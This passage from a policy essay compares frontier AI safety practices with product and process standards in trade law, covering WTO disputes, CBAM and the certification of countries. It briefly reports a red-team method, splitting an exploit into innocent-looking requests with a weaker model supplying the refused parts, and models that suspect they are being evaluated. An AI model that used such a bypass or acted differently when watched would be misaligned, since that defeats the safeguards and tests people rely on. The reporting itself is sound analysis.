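| Incident reporting | No | Either | Yes, by choosing whom to tell | Mixed |
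| Weight security | No | Use by a thief | Not usefully, since a thief needs only one copy | Production |
| Controls on internal deployment | No | Making | No | Production |
| Commitments to pause | Only if a release is late | Either | A release can, training cannot | Production |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Either | By workplace, not by market | Production |
| Board arrangements | No | Either | No | Production |

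Some of these entries are debatable. A developer cannot protect whistleblowers for the benefit of its French customers alone, but it can treat employees in Paris and San Francisco differently, so the practice can vary by place of work, as union rights do. System cards are public, like instruction manuals, but they mostly describe events inside the company. A developer can also tell some readers more than others. In the public version of the risk report that accompanies its system cards, for example, Anthropic withheld many of its indicators of how much AI is speeding up its research.

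The entries for filters and refusals are firmer, because outsiders have looked for both safeguards and found them. One contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1 and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Another, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get working attacks on known software flaws. It never got a complete attack from Fable alone, but in four sessions it got one by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the parts Fable would not. Anthropic hired both firms and published their results itself, but anyone with an account can run much the same tests.

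### When the test is a procedure and the result is a property

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, begins with a medicine that killed more than 100 people. In 1937 S.E. Massengill, an American drug company, sold a new liquid form of a common treatment for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. When patients began to die, a laboratory of the American Medical Association tested the liquid for toxicity and found diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze.

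Massengill's failure to test for toxicity was a fault in its procedure, but any competent laboratory could find the poison in the product itself. Dangerous-capability tests can likewise be part of either a product standard or a process standard. A rule that a model must not be able to guide a beginner through making a nerve agent is a product standard, while a rule that the developer must run certain tests at certain points in training is a process standard, even if both exist for the same reason. *Certified Safe* proposes combining the two. Its scheme, based on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft, would require a developer to show by experiment that the finished model met each condition for sale. The developer would also need the regulator's permission before training began, and to get it would have to estimate how the model's capabilities would grow.

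Frontier AI developers often test a model in a different form from the one they sell, whereas laboratories test a medicine in the form patients take. Anthropic ran its hacking tests with the filters off. It ran several of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version that lacked the usual training to refuse, because refusals lowered the scores. This is a sensible way to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but the results describe the model without those safeguards rather than the product on sale, and an ordinary customer cannot repeat the tests.

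An outsider with special access can repeat some of it. METR, which evaluates AI models, had ten working days with the same model to study how far it could automate AI research. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and said its work was not meant to verify whether the company had complied with any threshold in its policies. So an outsider can discover the property in principle, but how much they discover depends heavily on the developer's cooperation.

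Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it does once sold. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's latest pair of models more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

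### Whether filtered data leaves a trace

An outsider can try to find out whether a developer removed dangerous texts from the training data by quizzing the model on their subject, but a bad answer has several possible causes. The developer may have filtered the texts or trained the model to avoid the topic, or the model may not have learned it well. When someone quizzes Fable 5.2, the answer may also come from an older model, Opus 5, which handles biology requests that Fable 5.2's filters block, so the quiz may measure Opus 5's knowledge instead.

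A good answer is almost as hard to interpret. The developer may have filtered nothing, the filter may have let some texts through, or the model may have worked out the answer from harmless ones. The developer's own description rarely settles which of these happened. The account of training data in the card for Fable 5.1 has only one sentence on filtering, which says that Anthropic used several methods "including deduplication and classification". Readers can't tell from this which subjects, if any, Anthropic filtered.

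India's ban on certain chemicals in leather production, described earlier, followed a German product rule because the chemicals left a residue that buyers could test for. If filtering training data reliably left a model ignorant of a subject, a strict country could likewise require that ignorance and let the developer choose how to produce it. If filtering doesn't leave a reliable trace, the country has to ask for records of what the developer removed, and a rule that depends on those records works like a process standard.

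### Models that stay with their maker and models that leave

Most of these difficulties arise because customers usually reach a frontier model over the internet. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, and the customer receives only answers. Unlike a steelmaker, who cannot change a beam after it leaves the yard, a developer can change the product after selling it, for example by tightening a filter.

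The same safeguard can belong to both the product and its production. OpenAI uses AI classifiers to check Astra's reasoning and actions and to stop actions that look unauthorised. It says the system customers encounter is similar to the one that monitors its models inside the company. For customers, the system is part of the product because it can interrupt their work. In ChatGPT, the user may have to approve a paused action before the task continues. When software calls the model directly, the task stops. Inside OpenAI, the same kind of monitor is a control on internal deployment that customers never encounter.

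A developer that keeps control of its model can also continue to observe how customers use it. By default, Anthropic keeps records from users of its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. This makes incident reporting possible, whereas a maker of hammers can't monitor how they are used. If a customer misuses the model, the developer may well know before the authorities do.

A model whose weights the developer publishes for download is much more like a shipped good. Refusal training stays in the weights, although a skilled user can remove it with more training. Filters that run on the developer's computers are not included in the download. The developer cannot recall a copy or see what its owner does with it, and securing the weights has no purpose once anyone can download them.

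The detection test is easier to apply to a model with released weights, because an inspector can study the model directly, without having queries filtered or redirected to an older model. Developers would also find it harder to vary the safeguards by country, since weights published for one country soon reach the others. A strict market's requirements for released weights might therefore spread roughly as Vogel described for cars, if the developer wanted access to that market enough to meet them.

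### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells its most capable models in pairs. It launched the first pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, followed by versions 5.1 and 5.2. Both products in a pair use the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to the general public with filters that block much work in hacking and biology, and offers Mythos to organisations it has vetted, with some of those filters relaxed.

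The filters make a large difference in the fields they cover. Anthropic tested the 5.1 model with the filters off by asking it to turn crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. On most interfaces, a member of the public who asks Fable 5.1 for the same thing will get an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic therefore considers Fable's hacking ability nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 and doesn't report separate scores for Fable.

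Outside those fields the two products hardly differ. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Anthropic can also retune the filters. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 had, though the underlying model had also changed.

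Access has varied by country too. Export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored it to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. When Mythos 5.1 launched, the technology site tbreak reported that it was also limited to organisations in the United States.

Even without the filters, one set of weights can give different products. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests when a program called the model directly, and to 99.53% on the company's own website, where standing instructions precede every conversation. A regulator who tested only the website would overestimate how often the model responds harmlessly when software companies call it directly.

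OpenAI varies its safeguards in a different way, which helps to separate filters from refusal training. Its Daybreak programme gives approved security workers access in two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes Daybreak Blue as offering its general models with safeguards suited to defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models with extra training for security research, one of which, GPT-5.6-Cyber, Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* describes as built on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports how many of a set of sensitive requests each version completed:

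| Version | Outer filters | Extra security training | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | On | No | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Off | No | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | – | Yes | 95% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused them. OpenAI had to train the model further to stop it refusing. The figures are OpenAI's own, and it chose the requests, so the filters may matter more for milder ones. But the figures show that a developer can also vary refusal training by customer, though this requires some extra training and a second model to maintain.

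OpenAI has gone further in the same direction with Astra. The general version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write a demonstration attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI first gave full access to a small group of testers that, as Fortune (2026) reported, included the American government. OpenAI concedes in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits also prevent some legitimate defensive work. It later released GPT-6 Cyber, which International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes as a version of Astra trained for authorised research. Even among members of the public, Astra's safeguards are stricter for accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

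### Why this reverses the steel case

In the earlier examples, a second version was expensive for the car maker, which faced a product standard, and free for the steelmaker, which faced a process standard. The costs are reversed for frontier AI, where a second version is cheap under a product standard and expensive under a process standard.

A hypothetical developer has 600,000 business customers in lax markets, and a strict market begins to require a filter that blocks advanced security work. If the developer applied the filter everywhere, irritated customers in the lax markets would each spend $50 less a year, a loss of $30 million. Keeping a second filter setting for them, with its own tests and support, costs $5 million. The developer therefore keeps two settings, and the strict market's rule doesn't change the product in the lax markets.

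Suppose instead that the strict market requires the developer to remove certain texts from the training data, and that the loss in the lax markets would again be $30 million. A second version would now require a second training run. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, and projected that it would reach $1 billion by 2027 if trends held. Even at $100 million, a second run would cost more than the $30 million loss, so the developer trains one model and sells it to everyone. In the earlier notation, *c* × *Q* is the same in both cases, and only *F*, the cost of a second version, has changed.

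Vogel's mechanism requires that regulators in a strict market can threaten to exclude a product and that its producer saves money by following one standard everywhere. Regulators can test a model for the required filters and threaten to exclude it if they are missing, but the developer saves little by using the same filters everywhere. Using the same training practices everywhere saves a lot, but regulators cannot see whether the developer followed them. If a government found a way to make training practices a condition of sale, as the EU's AI Act does for certain duties, the effects could reach further than those of any filter.

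The same holds for some practices outside training. A developer that keeps copies of its weights in several countries could guard each copy differently, but a thief would target the least protected one, so it makes little sense to protect only the copies that serve the strict market. Company procedures also seem to be cheaper to run once than several times. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as one would expect if uniform procedures save money. But a single document doesn't prove that the company acts the same way under both regimes, and it covers only models subject to them.

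The reversal has limits. A developer could keep a model trained under lax rules out of the strict market and sell an older one there. Fable already routes blocked requests to older models, so switching particular users to a different model would not require new technology. Late stages of training, such as the extra training behind GPT-5.6-Cyber, presumably cost much less than the whole run, so rules on those stages would be easier to confine to one market. The argument is strongest for decisions that a developer makes once for a whole model, such as what to include in the training data and how to secure the weights.

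### Are most frontier commitments process standards?

In the table above, five of the eleven practices belong to production, two belong to the product, and four are mixed. The claim that most frontier commitments are process standards therefore depends on counting the mixed ones as process standards, and there is a good case for doing so. Developers generally promise to do something (to test, to filter, to report), and a model could give the same answers whether or not its developer kept the promise. The capability tests also often involve versions that no customer receives.

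*Certified Safe* lends this view some unexpected support. It begins as a scheme for product approval, under which a company may sell a model only after experiments show that it is safe. Yet it ends by recommending supervision from early development onwards, because thieves could take an unapproved model, or its developer could use it internally without selling it. Product testing clearly leaves out a lot if even a system built around it needs rules on production.

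The opposing case is that most of these commitments guard largely against what people will do with a finished model, which is the usual concern of a product standard. Weight security is the best example. Anthropic lists both theft controls and filters among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. This makes sense because the filters sit around the model, so somebody who stole the weights would have the model without them. A hosted model is also a continuing service, and its security is part of that service, as the lock on a vault is part of what a bank provides. That security matters to customers abroad as well as to those in the provider's home country.

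This second argument is right about the purpose of these rules, but a rule's purpose doesn't determine whether it spreads. A country may have good reason to want a foreign developer to guard its weights, yet it can't tell from the answers its residents buy whether the developer does so. For predicting spread, weight security, internal controls and company governance should therefore count as process standards, whatever harm they prevent.

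Capability tests are harder to classify, because the answer can depend on how much access a government has to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. A government with that kind of access can apply something close to a product standard. A government that can only buy a subscription to Fable can't fully test the model's hacking ability, because its hardest questions about hacking go to Opus 4.8 instead.

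## Import rules based on how a good was made

A country can refuse an imported product because of how it was made, even if the production method leaves no detectable trace in the product. In the earlier steel example, such a rule gave the foreign company a reason to fit filters, but only on the furnace that supplied the strict country. Governments have tried these rules on tuna, shrimp, furs, beef and steel. Their success has depended partly on trade law and partly on how easily exporters could comply without changing anything else at home.

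### Tuna and shrimp

The main treaty is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. Article III requires a country's internal rules to treat imports no less favourably than "like" domestic products. Article XI forbids import bans and quotas. Article XX lists exceptions, including measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources.

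In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and fishing crews used to drown many dolphins by setting nets around them to catch the tuna. The United States limited this practice in its own fleet and barred tuna from countries whose fleets killed too many dolphins. Mexico complained, and a GATT panel ruled in its favour in 1991. A second panel also ruled against the United States in 1994, after a European complaint.

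Both panels held that Article III covers only rules that affect products "as such". A fishing method leaves the tuna unchanged, so the ban counted as an import restriction under Article XI and needed an exception. The 1991 panel refused one because the dolphins lived outside American jurisdiction, and the 1994 panel did so because the ban could work only by making other countries change their policies.

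GATT's members never adopted either report, so neither was binding. Even so, the view that a rule about production is illegal unless it fits an exception became conventional wisdom, as Howse and Regan (2000) complain in *The Product/Process Distinction*.

In a 1998 ruling on shrimp imports, the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, made those exceptions much easier to use. American law required shrimp trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, trapdoors that let sea turtles out of the net. It also barred shrimp from countries without a comparable requirement. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. The Appellate Body held that a measure may qualify for an exception even if it makes market access depend on the exporting country's policies. It reasoned that any other reading would make most of the exceptions useless.

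The United States still lost because of how it had applied the law. It had required every exporting country to adopt essentially the American programme, and it had turned away shrimp caught with the devices if the country of origin lacked certification. It had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four complainants, who also got much less time to adjust. American officials then rewrote their guidelines to accept any programme of comparable effectiveness and offered talks and technical help. Malaysia challenged the ban again, but the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001.

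A government may therefore make imports depend on how goods are produced abroad if its purpose fits a listed exception and it treats exporters flexibly and even-handedly. This flexibility also affects what can spread to other countries. After 2001, an exporting country had to protect turtles about as well as the United States did, but it didn't have to copy American law.

### Whether the treaty distinguishes products from processes

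A government that relies on a GATT exception must justify its rule, and the rule's purpose must be one that GATT lists. Howse and Regan argue that many process rules need no exception, because nothing in GATT distinguishes them from product rules.

They first argue that Article III covers process rules. Its text applies to rules "affecting the internal sale" of products, and a rule on fishing methods plainly affects sales of tuna, which is why Mexico complained. The panels' reading, which excludes process rules from Article III, would also let some of them escape review altogether. Minnesota's former tax credit for small breweries, for example, was a process rule, since a small brewery's beer may be identical to a large one's. Article XI doesn't apply to the credit either, because it isn't a border measure. Process rules enforced inside a country would then face less scrutiny than product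 rules, which nobody intended.

Howse and Regan also argue that physical similarity cannot determine whether two products are "like". Two complex chemicals may differ by a single atom, yet nobody would call them like products if one is harmless and the other is a nerve poison. Vodka and the Japanese spirit shochu differ more, and a WTO ruling treated them as like. They propose that products are like if they do not differ in any way that matters to a genuine, non-protectionist policy. Two physically identical cans of tuna can differ in such a way if the tuna in one was caught by killing dolphins. A shop that sells a can usually reorders from the same supplier, so buying that tuna leads to more being caught the same way.

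They add that an even-handed rule does not discriminate, even if all tuna is alike. For example, if a country lets shops sell dolphin-unsafe tuna only on Thursdays, whether it is domestic or imported, foreign tuna gets the same treatment as domestic tuna.

Howse and Regan defend only rules that ignore national origin. Their example is Luiz, a fisherman who uses turtle-friendly nets in a country that doesn't require them. A process-based rule admits his shrimp, while a country-based rule excludes it because of where he comes from. They accept that country-based rules break the treaty unless an exception applies. The American tuna and shrimp bans were both country-based by this standard, so both would have needed an exception even under Howse and Regan's argument.

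The textual case for allowing origin-neutral process rules is strong, and the precedents against it are weak. When they wrote, only one adopted ruling had condemned such a rule, in a case about Minnesota's breweries where the United States had offered almost no policy justification. But the Appellate Body did not adopt their definition of likeness. In a 2001 case about asbestos, it judged likeness mainly by how far products compete with each other. On that approach, a difference in production counts if buyers care about it, and they often don't when the goods are otherwise identical.

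### Technical regulations and methods that leave no trace

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) adds duties for technical regulations. Governments must not make them more restrictive than their purpose requires, and should generally base them on international standards where suitable ones exist. Annex 1 defines a technical regulation as a mandatory document that lays down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". The definition's second sentence adds that the document may deal with labelling requirements "as they apply to a product, process or production method".

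The dispute is about the word "related", which on the narrow reading covers a production method only if it changes the product's characteristics. A ban on raising cattle with growth hormones would count, because hormones can leave residues in the meat, but a rule on a steel mill's emissions would not. Supporters of a broader reading point out that "related" is missing from the second sentence, so labels about methods that leave no trace in the product are covered even if bans on those methods are not. The WTO's rulings on the American dolphin-safe label took this approach. In 2014, in a case on the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body declined to settle how far the first sentence reaches.

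Trade lawyers therefore use a version of the detection test from the previous section and have similar trouble with it. Studies disagree on whether organic farming changes the food. Genetic modification is a production process that some governments regulate to protect consumers' health and others to protect neighbouring fields. The narrow reading is meant to keep process rules in check, but it may subject them to less control, because a process rule outside the TBT Agreement is subject only to GATT and not to the agreement's extra duties.

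### Do process rules let rich markets legislate for everybody else?

The 1991 tuna panel feared that if the exceptions extended that far, each country could set conservation policies that others would have to follow to keep their trading rights. In practice, the countries setting those policies would be the ones whose markets others depend on.

Howse and Regan reply that nobody punishes the foreign fisherman, who may still fish as he likes and sell to anyone else. The importing country decides only what crosses its own border. They question why the exporting country's sovereignty should include a say in what another country buys. They concede that large markets have great influence over small ones, but note that this would be true even if governments did nothing, because the tastes of rich consumers already shape what poor countries produce. Process rules also cause disputes between rich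 countries, such as the one between Europe and the United States over genetically modified food.

This seems right about law but less convincing about power. Consumers disagree with one another, so a producer who loses some of them can sell to the rest, whereas a ban removes all of them at once. An exporter that sends most of its output to one market also gains little from the freedom to sell elsewhere. Howse and Regan come close to admitting the problem when they discuss who should pay. They think a rich importer that helped poor fishermen buy turtle excluders would often be acting decently, but they reject a general duty to pay, partly because it could reward countries for behaving badly first.

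Critics also suspect protectionism, because a process rule at the border always helps domestic firms that already comply. Howse and Regan answer by distinguishing competitive from comparative advantage. If a country bans a harmful method only at home, foreign firms that still use it can undercut domestic ones, but this competitive advantage comes from the law, not from greater efficiency. People who value turtles lose as much when a foreign trawler kills one as when a domestic trawler does, so applying the rule to both removes a distortion. The argument works best for a harm that people in the importing country bear or care about wherever it happens. Howse and Regan themselves regard import rules based on labour law as suspect more often than environmental ones.

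### Forced labour and the missing court

Governments have recently made much more use of process-based import bans. Several countries had long had laws against importing goods made with forced labour but rarely used them, according to *International Forced Labor Import Bans* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Evidence of mass detention of Uyghurs in the Chinese region of Xinjiang and campaigners' work tracing supply chains changed that. Hillman and colleagues argue that such bans can comply with WTO law. GATT already contains one exception explicitly based on how goods are made, which covers products of prison labour.

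The American law on Xinjiang, passed in 2021, deals with the detection problem by reversing the burden of proof. Customs officers presume that goods made wholly or partly in the region involve forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise, so they don't have to find evidence in the goods themselves. Laura Murphy (2026), who argues for wider use of import bans, calls them probably the most effective tool any government has against forced labour beyond its borders. Her claim is about how the bans compare with other tools, and it doesn't establish how many workers they have freed.

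Whether these import rules are lawful under WTO agreements matters less than it did. *The Unilateralization of Trade Governance* (2022) explains that the WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning in 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can now prevent a final ruling by appealing to a tribunal that has no members. The EU and Brazil have amended their laws so that they can retaliate after a panel ruling alone.

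Panels still decide cases, and they do not accept every moral justification. *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (2026) reported that in early 2026 a panel ruled for China in a dispute over the American Inflation Reduction Act, rejecting the defence that the measures protected public morals. The article predicted that the United States would appeal "to the void". A large importer can thus keep a process rule that a panel has ruled against. The main restraint is the prospect of retaliation, which small exporters can hardly threaten.

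### Furs, beef and personal data

Three European measures show how much the wording of a condition can matter. In 1991 the European Community banned the leg-hold trap, which clamps an animal's leg, and barred certain furs from countries that still allowed it, unless their trapping methods met internationally agreed humane standards (European Commission, 1997). No such standards existed yet, so the threat of an import ban led to negotiations about what they should be.

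Canada and Russia concluded an agreement with the EU in 1997. The motive was to keep selling wild furs in Europe, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Agreement on International Humane Trapping Standards*. The agreement sets performance standards for traps used on 19 species, not including mink, fox and squirrel. Canada ratified it in 1999 and Russia only in 2008, according to the European Commission's *Humane trapping standards*, so it took more than ten years to enter into force.

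The United States accepted very similar standards in 1998, but in an "agreed minute", a looser document that each side implements through its own procedures. *European Union Humane Trapping Standards Agreement* recounts that the EU had threatened to block American furs unless the United States banned the trap or adopted agreed standards. The agreed minute kept the trade open. Princen (1999), in *The California Effect in the EC's External Relations*, counts the case as a success "to some extent", which seems fair. Europe got its trading partners to adopt rules on traps, but those partners had helped to decide how strict the rules would be, and trapping scientists have since criticised them as out of date.

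Princen's example of failure is Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef. The United States kept its policy, won a WTO ruling in 1998 because Europe had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment, and then put retaliatory tariffs on European goods. Princen attributes the failure partly to the higher cost of giving up hormones.

The type of condition may have mattered too. The beef ban applied to the animal, so an American rancher could raise some cattle without hormones, have officials certify them and sell them to Europe while treating the rest of the herd, as with the steelmaker's clean furnace. The fur ban applied to the country, so a trapper who used humane traps still couldn't sell his furs there if his government's rules fell short. This gives exporters like him a reason to lobby their government. Vogel's theory requires such a reason, and an ordinary process rule doesn't provide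 one.

The EU's 1995 data protection directive also set a condition for countries, restricting transfers of personal data to those without "adequate" protection, although companies could sometimes use approved contracts instead. American law did not qualify, but too much business depended on the transfers for either side to let them stop. In 2000 the two sides agreed on Safe Harbor, under which American companies could promise to follow a set of privacy principles and a federal regulator could act against those that broke the promise. Congress did not pass a general privacy law. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, but later arrangements have kept much the same form.

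| European measure | What has to qualify | Could one exporter comply alone? | Response in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-hold trap ban | The country's law or trapping methods | No | An understanding on trapping standards |
| Hormone-beef ban | The animal | Yes, with separate cattle | No change of policy |
| Data protection directive | The country's protection of data, or a contract | At first only by contract, later by joining Safe Harbor | A voluntary scheme for companies |

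Three cases can't distinguish this explanation from Princen's, because the fur condition was also the cheapest to meet. The beef case also fits the wider theory poorly. Europe's ban was close to a product standard, since hormones can leave residues and Europe justified the ban on grounds of consumers' health, but it still did not spread.

### An unused power in the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, members stopped trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and then banned imports from those countries of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members also had to consider extending the ban to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Electronics were the obvious example, because manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with one of the chemicals, which then evaporated.

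In 1993 the members decided that such a ban was not feasible. A customs officer can test a refrigerator's coolant, but a clean circuit board looks the same whichever solvent was used to clean it. Most important producing countries were joining the treaty by then, so the ban would have affected few countries. The power to impose it may still have encouraged some of them to join, since a country with a growing electronics industry couldn't be sure that members would never use it. That effect is hard to measure, and the restrictions that members did apply, along with money for poorer countries, also encouraged countries to join.

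### A price on carbon at the border

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) is the most elaborate attempt so far to charge imports for an aspect of their production that leaves no trace in the goods. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. European producers have to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. CBAM makes importers buy certificates for the emissions released in making a good (its "embedded" emissions), at a price linked to that of the allowances.

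If a mill outside the EU emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the certificate for each tonne emitted costs €80, an importer will pay 2 × €80 = €160 per tonne of steel once the charge applies in full in 2034. (All prices and emissions in this example are invented.) Until then, the EU reduces the charge to match the free allowances its own producers still receive. If the benchmark for those allowances is 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and producers get 97.5% of it free, as in 2026, the importer pays for 2 − (1.4 × 0.975) = 0.635 tonnes, or about €51 per tonne of steel.

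If the mill has no verified figures, the importer uses a default value set by the EU, plus a mark-up. At 2.6 tonnes, for example, the full charge is €208, so the mill's customers save €48 a tonne if it has its emissions verified. Customers of a mill that emits 3 tonnes would owe €240 on verified figures, so that mill does better without verification. The default therefore has to be high, or the dirtiest producers will use it to reduce the charge on their goods.

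The importer can also deduct a carbon price the producer has actually paid at home. If the exporting country charges €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the bill falls to 2 × (€80 − €30) = €100, and the exporting government has collected the other €60. If that government raised its price to €80, it would collect all €160 and the EU would collect nothing. The steel would cost the European buyer the same.

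This deduction gives the exporting government a financial reason to copy the rule, which the fur and beef bans lacked. The reason is stronger when more of the country's steel goes to the EU. If a country makes 10 million tonnes a year and sells 1 million to the EU, copying the rule would let it keep €160 million that would otherwise go to Europe. But if its carbon price covered the whole industry, its steelmakers would also pay €1.44 billion on steel sold elsewhere. That money would stay in the country, but the steelmakers would object.

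Exporters could also send Europe their cleanest steel and sell the rest elsewhere, with no change in total emissions. Howse and Regan considered this kind of diversion for shrimp and thought it would be small, because turtle-friendly shrimp costs more to catch and little of it would be sold in markets that pay no premium for it. Their argument doesn't apply well to steel, because mills that melt scrap in electric furnaces emit far less than blast furnaces and already compete on price everywhere. Exporters therefore have plenty of clean steel to redirect to Europe.

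Importers have been liable for the charge on goods brought in since 1 January 2026, but by late 2026 they had not yet paid it. Under amendments made in 2025, they can buy the certificates from February 2027. The same amendments exempted importers of less than 50 tonnes a year, who make up about 90% of importers but account for about 1% of the emissions. Russia opened a WTO dispute over the charge in 2025, and India has been among the charge's sharpest critics.

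Evidence that CBAM has made exporting countries adopt carbon pricing is suggestive at best. Turkey, which sells much of its steel and cement to the EU, passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for emissions trading. China extended its own carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in the same year, and India has been building one. These reactions fit the worked example. But China had planned to include heavy industry in its market well before the EU adopted CBAM, and all three governments have other reasons to price carbon. A proper test would compare countries by how much of the covered goods they sell to the EU, as Perkins and Neumayer did with cars and exhaust limits, and check whether the new carbon prices are high enough to change what mills do.

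### What a similar rule for AI would need

CBAM works, so far as it does, because carbon dioxide emissions can be measured in tonnes. An official can calculate a mill's emissions from its fuel and raw materials, compare two mills, and credit a foreign carbon tax against the European one. Most frontier safety practices have no such unit. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, can be counted, and the EU's AI Act uses it to identify the models with the heaviest duties. But compute measures a model's size, and a careless developer may use as much of it as a careful one, so a charge on compute would not reward care.

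A government could instead set conditions that a developer either meets or doesn't, such as testing a model before using it internally or keeping its weights on isolated machines. The rule requiring turtle excluder devices worked this way, because an inspector can see whether a net has one. For AI, the inspector would need to enter a foreign company, read its internal records and perhaps examine the systems that guard its most valuable asset. The company's home government might well refuse on national security grounds. The importing country could follow the example of the Xinjiang law's presumption or CBAM's high default values, and treat a developer without verified records as non-compliant. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, but someone both countries trust would still have to check the evidence.

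AI is "embedded in services and goods", according to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, and the two fall under different trade agreements. GATT and the TBT Agreement cover goods. A subscription to a model on a foreign company's computers is a service, covered by the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Under that agreement, a country must treat foreign suppliers like domestic ones only in sectors it has listed, so governments have more freedom in the others. But the agreement has no exception for conserving natural resources, which is the exception that allowed the shrimp ban to stand. Governments that needed an exception would have to rely on those for public order, public morals, life and health, or national security.

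No tribunal has ruled on how those grounds apply to an AI developer's safety practices. The law is also unclear for other restrictions on AI. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* finds that current rules prohibit, or may prohibit, many of the trade measures governments might use to protect jobs from AI.

Services also do not pass through customs, so to exclude a hosted model, a government would have to act against its paying customers, the local companies that resell it or the networks that carry it.

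### Certifying countries instead of developers

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way around some of these difficulties. States would set up an International AI Organization, which would certify countries and other jurisdictions whose AI regulation met international standards, but not companies or projects. Member states would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions, and might also stop exporting specialised chips to them. Trager and colleagues modelled the organisation on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering.

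*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the report, suggests that a few major states could start the scheme. The import ban would be one of the standards for certification, so each new member would close another market to outsiders. The scheme excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

Certifying countries makes verification much easier. The certifying organisation would review laws and regulators, and each government would inspect its own developers, so developers would not have to admit foreign inspectors. A developer could not satisfy the rule by making one compliant model for export while its home country regulated nothing. Certification would also cover developers that export nothing but whose internal use of AI or weak security may still endanger people in other countries.

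As Howse and Regan's fisherman example illustrates, a careful developer in an uncertified country would lose market access along with its careless neighbours. GATT forbids such country-based treatment unless an exception applies. Following Shrimp-Turtle, the organisation could partly address this problem by accepting any regulatory system of comparable effectiveness, negotiating with every affected country and allowing time to adjust. It could also admit goods from individual developers that proved their compliance, as the revised shrimp guidelines did for individual shipments, but this would again require foreign inspections and again leave a way around the rules.

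A more practical objection is that the ban is worded in two ways. The report covers goods whose supply chains embody AI, while the summary covers goods that "integrate AI systems". An uncertified country might sell members $40 billion of goods a year, of which $2 billion contain an AI system, such as cars with driver assistance. Engineers or managers might have used AI somewhere in making $30 billion of them. The narrow wording would cover 5% of these exports and the broad wording 75%, but to enforce the broad wording, customs officers would have to find out whether somebody consulted an AI model while designing a chair. The Montreal Protocol's members faced the same choice over circuit boards made with ozone-depleting chemicals, and restricted only goods that contained the chemicals.

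Neither wording obviously covers a subscription to a foreign model, so members would need a separate rule for services. The control on chips would be more effective here because it affects developers directly, whatever they sell and to whom, as long as the countries that make the chips are members.

Membership is therefore the hardest part. Few countries are home to frontier developers or make advanced chips. If those countries all join, the import ban is barely needed against the developers that matter most. If one stays out, the members have to give up its AI and many of its goods for the threat to be credible. Trager and colleagues reply in effect that even a partial consensus could grow, as it did in the bodies they used as models. That is plausible for a small country that wants chips and customers, but less so for one with its own chips, its own developers and a large home market, which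 could respond with its own ban.

The gap between law and practice would remain too. Trager and colleagues anticipated this problem, since a jurisdiction would fail certification if its rules were lax or if it did not enforce them. But the labour-rights data from 90 countries suggest that governments under pressure from their customers pass laws more readily than they enforce them, and an organisation that reviews governments would see the laws first.

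## Management-system certificates from ISO 14001 to ISO/IEC 42001

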